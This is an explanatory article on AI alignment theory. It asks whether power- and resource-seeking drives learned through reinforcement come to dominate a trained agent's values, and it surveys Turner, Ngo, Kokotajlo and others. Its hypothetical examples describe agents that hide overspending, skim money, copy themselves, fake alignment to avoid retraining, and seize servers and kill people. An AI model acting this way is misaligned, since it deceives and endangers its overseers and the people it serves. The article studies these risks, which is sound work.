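# Whether instrumentally useful drives come to dominate what a learned agent wants

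## Means, ends and values learned from reward

Instrumentally useful drives are learned tendencies to seek things that help with most tasks, such as money, computing power, new skills, open options or continued operation. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, disagree about what happens to these drives when developers train one agent on many tasks by rewarding success. Some expect the drives to become goals that the agent pursues for their own sake and that outweigh everything else it learned to value. Others expect more specific values to limit the drives. Still others think the drives will remain only means to other goals, or that a drive for reward itself would dominate. The arguments draw on reinforcement learning, decision theory and a theory of how people form their values.

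In a hypothetical example, a company trains an agent on a hundred kinds of office job, such as answering complaints, booking travel, repairing software and forecasting sales. For each job the agent has a budget and may rent extra computers. In eighty of these kinds, having spare money or computing power raises the chance of success. The company scores every finished job and trains the agent on the scores. After a while the agent reliably holds back part of its budget and rents machines early. That behaviour fits several accounts of what the agent wants.

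### What reward does to an agent

Reinforcement learning, the method the company uses, trains a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next, given its current situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable numbers. The agent acts, a *reward function* scores the result, and the training algorithm shifts the network's numbers so that actions followed by better scores become more probable in similar situations. Common policy-gradient methods scale each shift by the reward. Each such update is called a *reinforcement event*. This process works even if the agent never observes the score.

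In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily want reward, even though textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning as maximizing it. Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which triggers credit assignment, the process that identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely next time. Those thoughts might be "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". If the person was not thinking about reward, no thought about reward gets stronger. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing and picking up trash. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its training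 has not strengthened decisions to pursue it.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent scores only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training also favours reaching red things. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but the creatures it produced do not pursue fitness as such. In the office agent's training, high scores went along with finished jobs, satisfied customers and, in eighty kinds of job, spare money, so the agent could have come to care about any of these.

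Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's actions directly and do not have it plan with a learned model of the world. In the first version of the essay, Turner claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner later withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients, and in the corrected text claims only that reward raises the weight of certain actions in certain situations. Whether an update does so by strengthening the computations already at work depends on the network. Turner thinks this is likely, because a network should be easier to adjust along lines of reasoning it already has. Most arguments about instrumentally useful drives rely on the assumption that updates work this way.

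### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. If the office agent rents machines to finish a forecast on time, and would stop once they made no difference, computing power is an instrumental goal. If it would keep renting them anyway, computing power has become at least partly a final goal. *Terminalization* is the change of an instrumental goal into a final one.

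It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it wants money as a means or as an end. Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. One could offer the office agent a similar choice, with money in place of reward. But an agent that gives up today's job for money may be saving for tomorrow's jobs. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to make the money permanently useless and see whether the agent still collects it, which is the idea behind a *devaluation test*.

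Trainers can also mix means with ends when they design the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how best to get it. A company that adds a small bonus for every unspent dollar has written one of its own means into the agent's reward.

Some means are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) illustrates the case for self-protection with a robot whose goal is to play good chess.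 The robot has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess when it is switched off. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Omohundro's drives come from reasoning rather than from a history of reward. The chess robot only has to work out that being off would stop it from playing, even if it has never been rewarded for staying on. The office agent may have acquired its habit of saving money without such reasoning, because saving was repeatedly rewarded. A reasoned drive should disappear when the reason for it does, but a trained habit might persist.

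Bostrom's statement also contains an inference that needs defending. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue those things, and that agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, and Thorstad wants to be paid every month. But Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, so wanting money doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught. An agent with several values can refuse to pursue something extremely useful if getting it would conflict with its other values.

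### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the convergence thesis into mathematics. They use Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

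where V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself (which the agent can no longer influence), γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and E is an average over possible reward functions. A state has a lot of power, then, if an agent there could do well by many different standards. The central proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose the office agent can end up switched off or can settle for good into any one of three working states, and only the long-run average reward counts. Four different rewards can go to these four states in 24 ways. Switching off gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this: in environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid shutdown.

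The paper states that its results cover optimal policies in finite models, and that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. A move toward greater power is also not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of its small example environments, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the move toward greater power has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal when rewards are random.

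Even a theorem without these restrictions would not establish what a trained agent wants. The mathematics starts with a given reward function and is used to work out which actions score best under it. In this model, power is therefore a means by construction and cannot become an end. The model also leaves out training, and if Turner's argument about pizza and trash is right, training need not make the reward function the agent's goal.

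Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumptions specific to reinforcement learning and asks what an agent with randomly drawn final goals would choose. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose one option over another if the first offers all the second's prospects and more. It will almost certainly choose an option that widens its prospects in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might. But most real options open some prospects and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict what such agents do.

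The proof relies on a choice between two kinds of control. In an example with ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers to rule the disaster out, because it then gets a good outcome for certain instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Which option confers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which is what we were trying to predict. The problem fades for an agent that can gain near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything suits almost every goal. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI agents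 will be anything like random.

Thorstad develops that last point, arguing that an agent acts on the values it has. Most ways of shuffling those values may favour avoiding shutdown, but the number of shuffles is "motivationally inert". Someone who helps an old woman across the street could in principle have had the reverse values and robbed her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one. Judging how easily an agent could have ended up with other values requires knowing how it learned the ones it has, and the theorem doesn't cover learning.

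This objection to the theorem seems right, but it is less reassuring about trained agents than Thorstad suggests. Thorstad expects a capable learner with reasonably good training data to end up with tolerable values. But a real training history can favor power in a way that random goals do not. The office agent's history does, because spare money helped in eighty out of a hundred kinds of job.

### Values that depend on the situation

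Shard theory tries to describe how such a history turns into values. Turner and Quintin Pope developed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives its core claim that values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events and activated by particular contexts. The theory calls these influences *shards*. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has something like a friendship shard, which pushes toward certain choices when friends are present or on their mind but has little effect while they fill in a tax return.

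For the office agent, the theory predicts a collection of *context-bound values*, each active in situations like those in which it formed. Handling complaints might leave the agent with a concern for customers, and repairing software might leave it with a dislike of untested code. The habit of keeping money in reserve would also be a shard, but an unusual one, because its contexts cover most of the agent's work. It has a large *breadth of reinforcement*, meaning the share of training situations in which a drive or value was active and rewarded. Turner's essay describes a similar possibility for reward. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward might gain strength from all of them, while the thinking specific to each task gains strength only from that task. Turner adds that the same training selects equally hard for agents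 that simply do the rewarded activities.

### Three claims about a drive for power

People who worry that an agent like this will end up wanting power above all are making three claims, and they often argue for one but conclude another.

The weakest claim is that the agent forms a final goal of having money or computing power, wanting it partly for its own sake. That goal may still be minor. Turner's essay similarly predicts that generally intelligent agents will value reward to some degree, but that it will not be a primary motivator.

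A stronger claim is that the drive for power becomes the agent's strongest single drive, so that it outweighs any one other value. This is still weaker than *dominance*, which means that the drive decides what the agent does in most situations where it conflicts with the agent's other values. The difference shows up in a simplified example where values add up, and an agent gives spare money a weight of 5, honesty 3 and concern for the customer 3. When a customer pays twice by mistake, honesty and concern for the customer together outweigh money by 6 to 5, although neither would alone, and the agent returns the payment. In a forecasting job with no customer, the same agent can go over budget on rented machines if it leaves them out of its report. Concern for the customer is now inactive, money outweighs honesty by 5 to 3, and the agent hides the expense. Whether the drive dominates therefore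 depends on both its strength and how often the values that could oppose it are active together.

An instrumental drive can dominate an agent's behaviour without becoming a final goal. An agent could choose money over its other goals in nearly every conflict because it judges, correctly or not, that the money will serve those goals later. A devaluation test could identify such an agent, which should stop collecting money once it is worthless. The test could also show that another agent wants money for its own sake, but not whether that agent would lie to a customer to get it.

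## The case that broadly reinforced drives take over

Training rewarded the office agent for keeping spare money in eighty kinds of job, but for being considerate to customers only in the jobs that had customers. Several researchers think such differences in how broadly a drive is rewarded strongly affect what an agent ends up wanting. If they are right, drives for money, computing power and similar resources have an advantage over most other drives the agent could learn.

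### Goals that pay off almost everywhere

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in August 2022, in the first version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. He imagines developers training one neural network on a wide range of computer tasks until it matches or exceeds people at most of them. Some of the goals it picks up will be specific to one kind of task. Learning to trade stocks might lead it to value profitable trades, and learning to write apps might lead it to value users' attention. Ngo worries more about goals that carry over to new tasks, and expects these to be the ones "strongly reinforced across a broad range of environments".

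Three kinds of goal could be broadly reinforced. The first includes obedience and honesty, which developers try to reward everywhere. The second comes from flaws in supervision, such as the goal of giving answers that sound plausible whether or not they are true. The third consists of goals that are useful in most environments, such as Ngo's examples of curiosity, empowerment and making money. Developers would like an agent to seek money only as a step toward something they want, but Ngo expects that the agent may also come to seek it for its own sake.

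Ngo sees an early sign of this in agents that the AI company DeepMind trained on many different games in a simulated world called XLand. The agents learned to experiment, to use simple tools and to switch to easier targets when they could, all of which helped in many of the games. Ngo calls these habits heuristics and distinguishes them from goals. An agent follows a heuristic when it goes straight from a situation to an action, and pursues a goal when it chooses actions by evaluating their outcomes. The XLand results therefore show that varied training produces broadly useful habits, but not that the agents wanted anything for its own sake.

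Ngo later called such goals "convergent final goals", in a comment under Ngo's essay *Value systematization* (2023). A reader had asked why an AI would want power for its own sake, when human movements such as Black Lives Matter seek it only to help people or change society. Ngo answered that the usual account of AI seeking power as a means also has to assume some final goals. The natural candidates are goals related to what training rewarded, which probably include curiosity, getting access to tools and stockpiling resources. Ngo mainly expects an agent to build its values around convergent final goals. It might build them around something else, but Ngo finds those cases harder to reason about. Ngo adds that many people also treat curiosity and success almost as ends.

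*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), a revised version of the 2022 report, explains more fully why these goals would survive training. It starts from the idea that an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward. In narrow training, many things are correlated with reward by accident, as the color red was in Turner's example. Training on a wider range of tasks removes most of these accidental correlations, because red is unrelated to reward in the next task. But many real tasks require resources, so the correlation between resources and reward survives. The paper compares this to the human desire for prestige, which evolved because prestige was correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors. On this account, broader training, the usual remedy for accidental goals, does not work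 against a drive for resources, and could leave it as one of the few unintended goals that training still reinforces.

### Turner's argument about power

Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained by reinforcement need not want reward, and in November 2024 that it may well want power. The later argument has six premises. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision. Doing so will reinforce whatever behavior completes tasks reliably and make that behavior generalize. Many tasks involve seeking power. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power, and training will repeatedly reinforce it for doing so. The last premise is that the reinforced circuits probably prioritize getting power for the AI's own sake, not just for the user's benefit. Turner concludes that the AI likely seeks power for itself when it can. Another published version of the argument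 replaces "likely" with "a decent chance".

The last premise is the doubtful one, because an agent that seeks power only for its user fits the other five equally well. Turner worries that both kinds of agent take the same actions, so rewarding those actions may strengthen either motive. Checking each step of the work doesn't help, because the steps look the same too. Turner therefore hopes for training methods that respond to a network's internal activity as well as its actions.

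This shows that ordinary reward does not rule out the unwanted motive, but it does not show that this motive is the more likely one. Something else has to determine which motive develops, such as which is easier for the network to represent. The premise also relies on the assumption that updates strengthen the computations already active in the network.

Turner describes a weak and a strong version of the drive. In the weak version, the AI buys a little more computing power than it needs, bargains so aggressively that it damages business relationships, and skims a bit of the money it earns for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner calls this annoying and wasteful but not dangerous. Apart from the skimming, each decision could look like an innocent mistake, and the drive would appear only as a slight bias across many decisions.

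In the strong version, the AI copies itself to other computers "just in case" something happens to the original. It might reason that its current setup could be interrupted, so spending a small sum on a backup would serve the user best. Turner notes that we would call this motivated reasoning in a person. Such an AI might care about people and believe that it is loyal to its user while it takes more and more power. It doesn't need a long-term plan against humanity. Asking a second AI to check its reasoning might not help much if the second AI has the same bias.

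Turner uses the argument to predict that agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. The writer Gwern replied that any sensible agent would keep some savings or spare computing power as a means to other ends.

Turner also compares the drive to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. Training rewards chatbots for answers that people approve of. Turner hypothesizes that it reinforces sycophancy because flattery raises approval on many kinds of question and is easy for a chatbot to discover. If this is right, a tendency that earns reward in many situations can become established even though nobody intended it. But a sycophantic chatbot still mostly answers the question, so the analogy suggests that a drive for power would distort an agent's work, and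 gives less reason to think that it would replace the agent's other goals.

### What three forecasters expect

Kokotajlo (2025) considers the same possibility in *AI Goals Forecast*, background research for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. The forecast concerns Agent-3, an imagined AI that can do the work of a human research engineer and runs as 200,000 copies inside the company that built it. Its training includes video games, mathematics and programming problems, everyday computer tasks and records of earlier versions doing AI research. About 95% of the company's research effort and experimental computing power goes into making its AIs more capable at such tasks. If breadth of reinforcement matters, it should matter most in this kind of training.

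Kokotajlo sorts Agent-3's possible goals into six categories: the goals its developers wrote down, the goals they intended, a distorted version of either, reward itself, proxies together with instrumentally convergent goals, and everything else. A proxy is something that coincided with reward in training and that the agent still pursues where the two no longer coincide. Kokotajlo's main illustration is an experiment in which a small network learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top right area. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese toward the top right corner. In a hypothetical example, Agent-3 has played thousands of video games and has come to want scores to go up, so it gets distracted from its work if someone adds a shiny score counter to its office chat.

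Instrumentally convergent goals are a special case because they correlate with reward in a wide range of environments, not just in one kind of maze or game. Kokotajlo explicitly says that, under this hypothesis, they are final goals. An agent might develop curiosity and a drive to accumulate resources because learning and resources are often useful. It might even develop something like boredom, because very repetitive situations are often traps and trying something new is often the way out.

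The forecast records an objection to this, that such goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies". Many things go along with reward in training, and only a few of them are resources or knowledge. Thorstad's objection to counting possible values also applies to counting proxies. The breadth of these drives is also a partial answer, since most proxies go along with reward in only a few environments. The forecast also records the objection that the goals developers intend are good guides to reward, so the agent might simply learn those. Breadth is a weaker answer to this objection, because training also rewards obedience very broadly.

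Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely each category is to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. For proxies and instrumentally convergent goals, they answered 50%, 80% and 50% respectively. These numbers are only a loose guide to whether Agent-3 would want power, because the category includes every other proxy too. Someone certain that Agent-3 would care strongly about score counters but not about resources should answer 100%.

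The forecasters also allowed several categories to be prominent at once. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six categories add up to 260%, and Larsen's and Lifland's to 250% each, so each forecaster expects two or three categories to be prominent on average. All three also think it at least 80% likely that Agent-3 will pursue different goals in different circumstances. One drive could still win most conflicts, but none of these probabilities measures that. In the *AI 2027* scenario, proxies and instrumentally convergent goals become the goals of Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, whose training distorts the written goals more heavily. The forecast describes the scenario as one specific choice among very uncertain possibilities.

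### From having a drive to being ruled by it

Ngo's, Turner's and Kokotajlo's ideas can be combined into a longer argument whose conclusion is dominance:

1. Resources, capability, options and survival help with a large share of the tasks on which developers train the agent.
2. The agent often succeeds by seeking these things, so training rewards it for seeking them.
3. The rewards strengthen a tendency to want these things for their own sake, as well as for the task at hand.
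4. The agent therefore acquires a final goal of having resources or power.
5. This goal becomes stronger than any context-bound value, because training rewarded it in more situations.
6. The values that could jointly oppose it are often inactive, or leave gaps that it can exploit.
7. When the agent reflects on its values, it reorganizes them around power, and the others lose influence.
8. The drive for power therefore decides most conflicts with the agent's other values.

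Between steps 4 and 5, the argument moves from the claim that a drive forms to the claim that it dominates. Turner's six premises support the steps up to step 4. His conclusion, that the AI seeks power for itself when it can, would be true even of an agent that skims a little money but otherwise serves its user well. The forecast is also mostly about whether such goals will form and be noticeable.

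Turner's self-copying example does go further, because there the drive wins a conflict by changing what the AI believes about its user's interests. In the earlier double-payment example, money had a weight of 5 and lost to honesty and concern for the customer, which had weights of 3 each. If the agent persuaded itself that a larger reserve would help this customer more than a refund, concern for the customer would also favor keeping the money, and honesty would lose by 8 to 3. A drive that can change which option other values favor does not have to outweigh them. If agents reasoned this way in most conflicts, the drive would dominate, but Turner gives no argument that they would.

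#### Does breadth make a drive stronger?

Ngo's claim that broadly reinforced goals generalize best is about where a goal stays active, not how much it counts when another value opposes it. Money is also not the only broadly reinforced goal. If the office agent has to follow instructions in all hundred kinds of job, obedience has a breadth of 100%, compared with 80% for spare money. Ngo expects goals such as obedience to be the main influence on behavior early in training, while people can still notice exceptions and penalize them.

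Ngo expects this to change once agents understand how their training works. Obedience loses reward whenever the people or programs that score the work reward the wrong thing. Suppose that in five of the hundred kinds of job, the office agent would score higher by quietly breaking an instruction. Training in those five would tend to weaken an obedient agent's obedience. An agent that wanted to accumulate money over many years would have a reason to do whatever scored best in all hundred, because high scores would make the company more likely to keep using it and training less likely to change its goals. Scoring well for such reasons is called *deceptive alignment*. Training would then reinforce the goal of making money even in the twenty kinds of job where spare money is useless.

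This mechanism could explain how a drive for money becomes stronger relative to obedience, but it would help other long-term goals just as much, since an agent that wanted to plant forests would have the same reasons to score well. Convergent goals might still benefit more than most, according to Ngo, because goals such as making money extend naturally beyond a single task, unlike a wish to finish today's forecast. But Ngo also thinks that training would reinforce the goal of getting reward "more consistently than any other goals", because an agent with that goal never passes up a chance to score higher. If the strength of a drive depended only on how broadly training reinforced it, a drive for reward should become stronger than a drive for money.

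#### Gaps in the other values

Even if an agent's strongest drive were for power, several of its other values together could hold that drive back. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might learn goals that prevent it from seeking power. They doubt that these goals would be enough because of the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, in which an agent that strongly optimizes for one thing finds even small gaps in its constraints. For example, an office agent that refuses to exceed its own budget might ask another department's agent to rent machines for it.

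The authors think that the more situations an agent can handle, the less likely its obedience is to generalize in a way that rules out every such strategy. The agent would understand that people don't want it to gain power, but that understanding might not motivate it. The drive for power, meanwhile, would extend easily to new situations. The authors compare this drive to the human wish for approval, which evolved in small groups and now leads people to seek approval from millions of strangers.

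This argument assumes that the drive directs the planning while the other values only forbid certain plans. An agent whose honesty also guides which plans it looks for might never search for gaps in what its values forbid. The human example is also partly evidence against the argument, since people have extended their concern for others from their own group to strangers on other continents.

#### Values that merge

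The step about reflection draws on *Value systematization*. Ngo uses the term for the process by which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose adherents start with moral intuitions much like everyone else's and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Along the way, someone who valued honesty for its own sake may conclude that it is only a means, which is the reverse of terminalization, and start to lie whenever lying is useful.

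Ngo expects an AI to start with a mixture of values, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources. Its behavior would be broadly acceptable at first, because extreme misbehavior would conflict with many of these values. The danger is that the values of curiosity, tools and resources might merge into one, which Ngo describes as "gaining power over the world". In shard theory terms, some shards would form a coalition that leaves the others with almost no influence. Ngo therefore distrusts arguments that an AI is safe because it has many shards.

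Further training might then remove the values that did not merge. If all but one of an agent's values have merged into something simple, the remaining one accounts for a large share of the total complexity. Neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, so training could discard it. For example, once the office agent's interests in money, computing power and new skills had become one interest in power, training might remove its dislike of untested code.

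But Ngo suggests that obedience and human morality might also merge into a wish to do what people would want under ideal conditions, and that morality and cooperation with other AIs might merge into general benevolence. Values can also become narrower. An agent that values resources in general, and is then trained in an environment where money is the only resource, might end up valuing only money. A hidden goal that rarely affects what an agent does could vanish for the same reason. Ngo also expects AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because a large network has less need to save space.

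It is also unclear why an agent would merge its values. One commenter on the essay objected that an agent with three final goals has no reason to replace them with a fourth that summarizes them, since it could use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that an agent with separate values often has no clear way to choose when they conflict, and that a capable mind will try to fix parts of its thinking that don't make sense. The commenter answered that the agent's wish for simplicity would have to outweigh the values it was simplifying, and pointed out that having no values would be simplest. Another commenter asked why an agent couldn't act on whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people often do.

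Ngo's reply gives an agent a reason to tidy up its values, but no reason to end up valuing power in particular. The office agent could settle its conflicts just as clearly by asking what the company would want as by asking what would bring the agent itself the most power.

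## The case that context-bound values hold such drives in check

An agent can have power as a final goal and still act mostly on another value. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines an agent that ends up organizing its plans around diamonds, even though training gives it a drive for power and keeps strengthening that drive. He made up many of the details and does not claim that events will go this way. Two years later, he argued that AI may well want power for itself. He chose diamonds to set aside the difficulty of describing human values and ask only whether developers can give an AI a lasting value of their choosing. The AI in the story kills everyone, but that doesn't matter for this question.

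### How the diamond story goes

The developers start with a large network that has learned to predict text, images and other data, an unusual amount of it about diamonds. They then teach it to control a robot by having it imitate people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to have a concept of a diamond by this point, because having one helps it predict what it will see and what people will do.

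Next, the developers use reinforcement learning to make the agent want diamonds. They reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object. Turner imagines 50 to 1,000 such trials. One simple change to the network that fits them all would make the agent tend to approach when a diamond is nearby. At this stage the agent knows nothing about its training, so it can't be approaching diamonds just to look good to its trainers.

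The tasks then get harder. The agent plays simulated chess and finds its way through real mazes, and whenever it finishes a task, it gets to be near a diamond and receives reward. It learns to plan for diamonds it can't yet see. The developers also offer it gambles, penalizing it for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the agent to go for more diamonds overall. Turner thinks it may also teach the agent to care somewhat about reward.

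Seeking power helps with many of these tasks, so training reinforces that too. Turner specifies that this drive becomes terminalized. The agent can still work out that power would get it more diamonds, but it now also wants power for its own sake. It also picks up weaker values for reward, games and human approval.

Eventually the agent becomes capable of reflection. It learns how its values affect its decisions and how training changes those values. It sees that further training would strengthen its drive for power relative to its other values, so it takes steps to prevent this. It also takes over server farms around the world and kills everyone, which leaves it free to improve itself slowly and carefully. It finally combines its values into one stable set of preferences, in which diamonds count the most and power still carries some weight.

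Turner therefore accepts that a broadly useful drive can become a final goal, but does not expect it to win most conflicts. The story contains four reasons for this: diamonds are present at every reward, other values count against plans that sacrifice them, the agent foresees and prevents changes to its values, and the values finally settle into a joint policy. An agent could have some of these protections without the others.

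### A value present at every reward

Training on a task such as chess or mazes strengthens whatever helps with that task. Both tasks strengthen the diamond value, and Turner expects it to become the strongest value because it is involved in every reward. If a drive for power grows strong because many tasks reinforce it, a value that even more tasks reinforce should grow stronger.

Most of what the office agent learned has no shared outcome comparable to a diamond, because its jobs end in different results, such as a satisfied customer, a confirmed booking or a working program. Kokotajlo describes a similar pattern in Agent-3's training. The developers' written principles matter for a small portion of the tasks, often chatbot-like ones or harmful requests, and have little bearing on much of the computer work and AI research. Honesty in Agent-3 therefore resembles the diamond value less than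 it does the approval value in Turner's story, which stays weak because human approval caused few of the rewards.

The diamond value also does not stay context-bound. It starts as a reflex triggered by seeing a diamond and ends up active in most situations. The story therefore only weakly supports the idea that a collection of context-bound values can hold back a drive for power. It better supports a training method in which developers pick one value, teach it first and tie it to every later reward. The company could try this with the goal of doing what the company asked for, since it could reward that in all hundred kinds of job.

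Even then, having the chosen thing present whenever the agent gets reward may not be enough. In shard theory, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to an action. An agent playing chess might think about its king and its pawns for forty moves, and about the diamond only once the game is over. Turner claims that the diamond value gets credit to the extent that it guided the agent's decisions. He would also need to show that it would keep guiding them in long and difficult tasks.

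Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, raised a related objection in a reply that same month. He argued that training that stays focused on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers toward them, and that once the tasks require real thinking, the rewards will also promote internal goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks do require thinking, and that he doesn't mind if the agent has such goals as well. This is a fair answer to whether a diamond value would form at all, but it gives no reason to expect that value to stay ahead of the others. Another critic of Turner's essay thought he underestimated convergent instrumental goals and overestimated how naturally a network would learn the concept of a diamond, but didn't explain why.

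Another risk is that something other than diamonds matches the rewards better. Suppose the trainers sometimes mistake a convincing fake for a diamond and reward the robot for approaching it. Then "looks like a diamond to people" fits every reward, including the few that "is a diamond" misses. One commenter considered this a fatal flaw in the story. Turner replied that "looks like a diamond to people" is a more complicated concept, and that training would do little to develop it when the simpler value already earns most of the reward. Quintin Pope expected the agent to acquire both values. But if breadth determines which value dominates, small reward errors matter a lot, because the dominant value will be the one that fits the rewards most exactly.

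### Values that bid against each other

Shard theory describes decisions as a kind of *bidding*, in which each active value makes some plans more likely and others less likely. Turner and Pope give the example of a small child who wants juice and also wants to go to a friendly adult. The wish for juice counts in favor of plans that lead to juice and perhaps against plans that don't. A child who kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult would reach neither, so learning favors settling on one coherent plan.

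If a plan gained power but lost many diamonds, the drive for power would count for it and the diamond value would count against it. But bidding only holds back plans that conflict with another of the agent's values. When Turner's agent takes over the world's server farms, it gets more power and can also make more diamonds. Nothing it cares about strongly counts against killing people. The drive for power does not dominate this agent, but the people in the story fare just as badly as if it did. An agent's values can protect people from its pursuit of power only if some of those values are about people and are active when the agent makes its plans.

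Even then, Ngo and colleagues expect such values to generalize less well than a drive for power and to leave gaps that the drive can exploit. Their example is an agent that values both honesty and making money, and whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. To make money, the agent needs only one scheme that exploits the difference, whereas to stay honest it has to classify every scheme correctly.

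Turner responds to arguments like this that values don't have to be perfect, because an agent uses them to guide its search for plans as well as to judge the results. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about her assessment of his work, he has a reason to look for plans that she will mistake for hard work. He has no such reason if she instead makes him care about working hard, since he can see that those plans wouldn't involve much work. An agent that values honesty would likewise not look for lies that it fails to recognize as lies.

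This seems right for an agent whose only relevant value is honesty, since honesty gives it no reason to look for gaps in its own idea of honesty. It is less convincing if the agent also has a drive for money, which does give it such a reason.

Some values that constrain an agent may also generalize better than the argument suggests. Ngo and colleagues themselves report that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. They suggest it had learned a general notion of obedience, which may be simpler for a network to represent than obedience in one language. By the same reasoning, "be honest" may be simpler than "be honest to customers". That would help honesty generalize to new situations, although small gaps would remain in what the agent counts as honest.

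### Principles that rule options out first

A value can hold a drive for power in check without outweighing it, if the value takes effect first. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways an agent can combine several goals. In a *weighted compromise*, it cares about all of them at once and trades them off, like a person who mostly pursues their own career and family but gives 10% of their income to charity. In an *if-else compromise*, it pursues one goal under certain conditions and another goal otherwise. Kokotajlo's example is a company that pursues profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck all around it and people were begging for help.

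Kokotajlo suggests that companies with lofty missions may often make a kind of if-else compromise, in which they first discard any options that clearly conflict with the mission and then pick whichever remaining option brings the most profit, power or prestige. He thinks many people who see themselves as altruistic also behave like this. Agent-3 might similarly do whatever earns reward in 95% of circumstances, but follow its written principles in the 5% where they unambiguously require or forbid something.

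In the earlier forecasting example, the office agent hid its overspending because money outweighed honesty. If it instead discarded every option that involved a false report before weighing the rest, it would report the rented machines, even if money had ten times the weight. Arguments that a drive for power will become very strong therefore don't show that it will overcome such a principle.

However, under this principle the office agent could still prefer money to a customer's interests whenever it didn't have to lie, so the drive could decide most conflicts and count as dominant. The principle also applies only to clear cases. Kokotajlo notes that a company with a lofty mission rarely does anything blatantly at odds with it, but does many things that it can rationalize. Similarly, the office agent might file a report that is accurate but too vague for anyone to notice the overspending.

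An agent with an if-else principle may also do little to protect it. Kokotajlo points out that the company that would help in a disaster does not donate to disaster relief elsewhere or prepare for a disaster nearby. Its concern is real when a disaster occurs but doesn't influence its planning before then. An agent with a similar principle against lying might refuse to lie today but do nothing to stop its training from gradually weakening the principle.

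Kokotajlo bases these ideas on comparisons with people and organizations, and doesn't present experiments showing that trained agents work this way. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland all consider if-else compromises likely, but their forecasts differ on weighted ones. Kokotajlo gives a 40% chance that weighted compromises will feature prominently in Agent-3's goals, while Larsen gives 90% and Lifland 80%.

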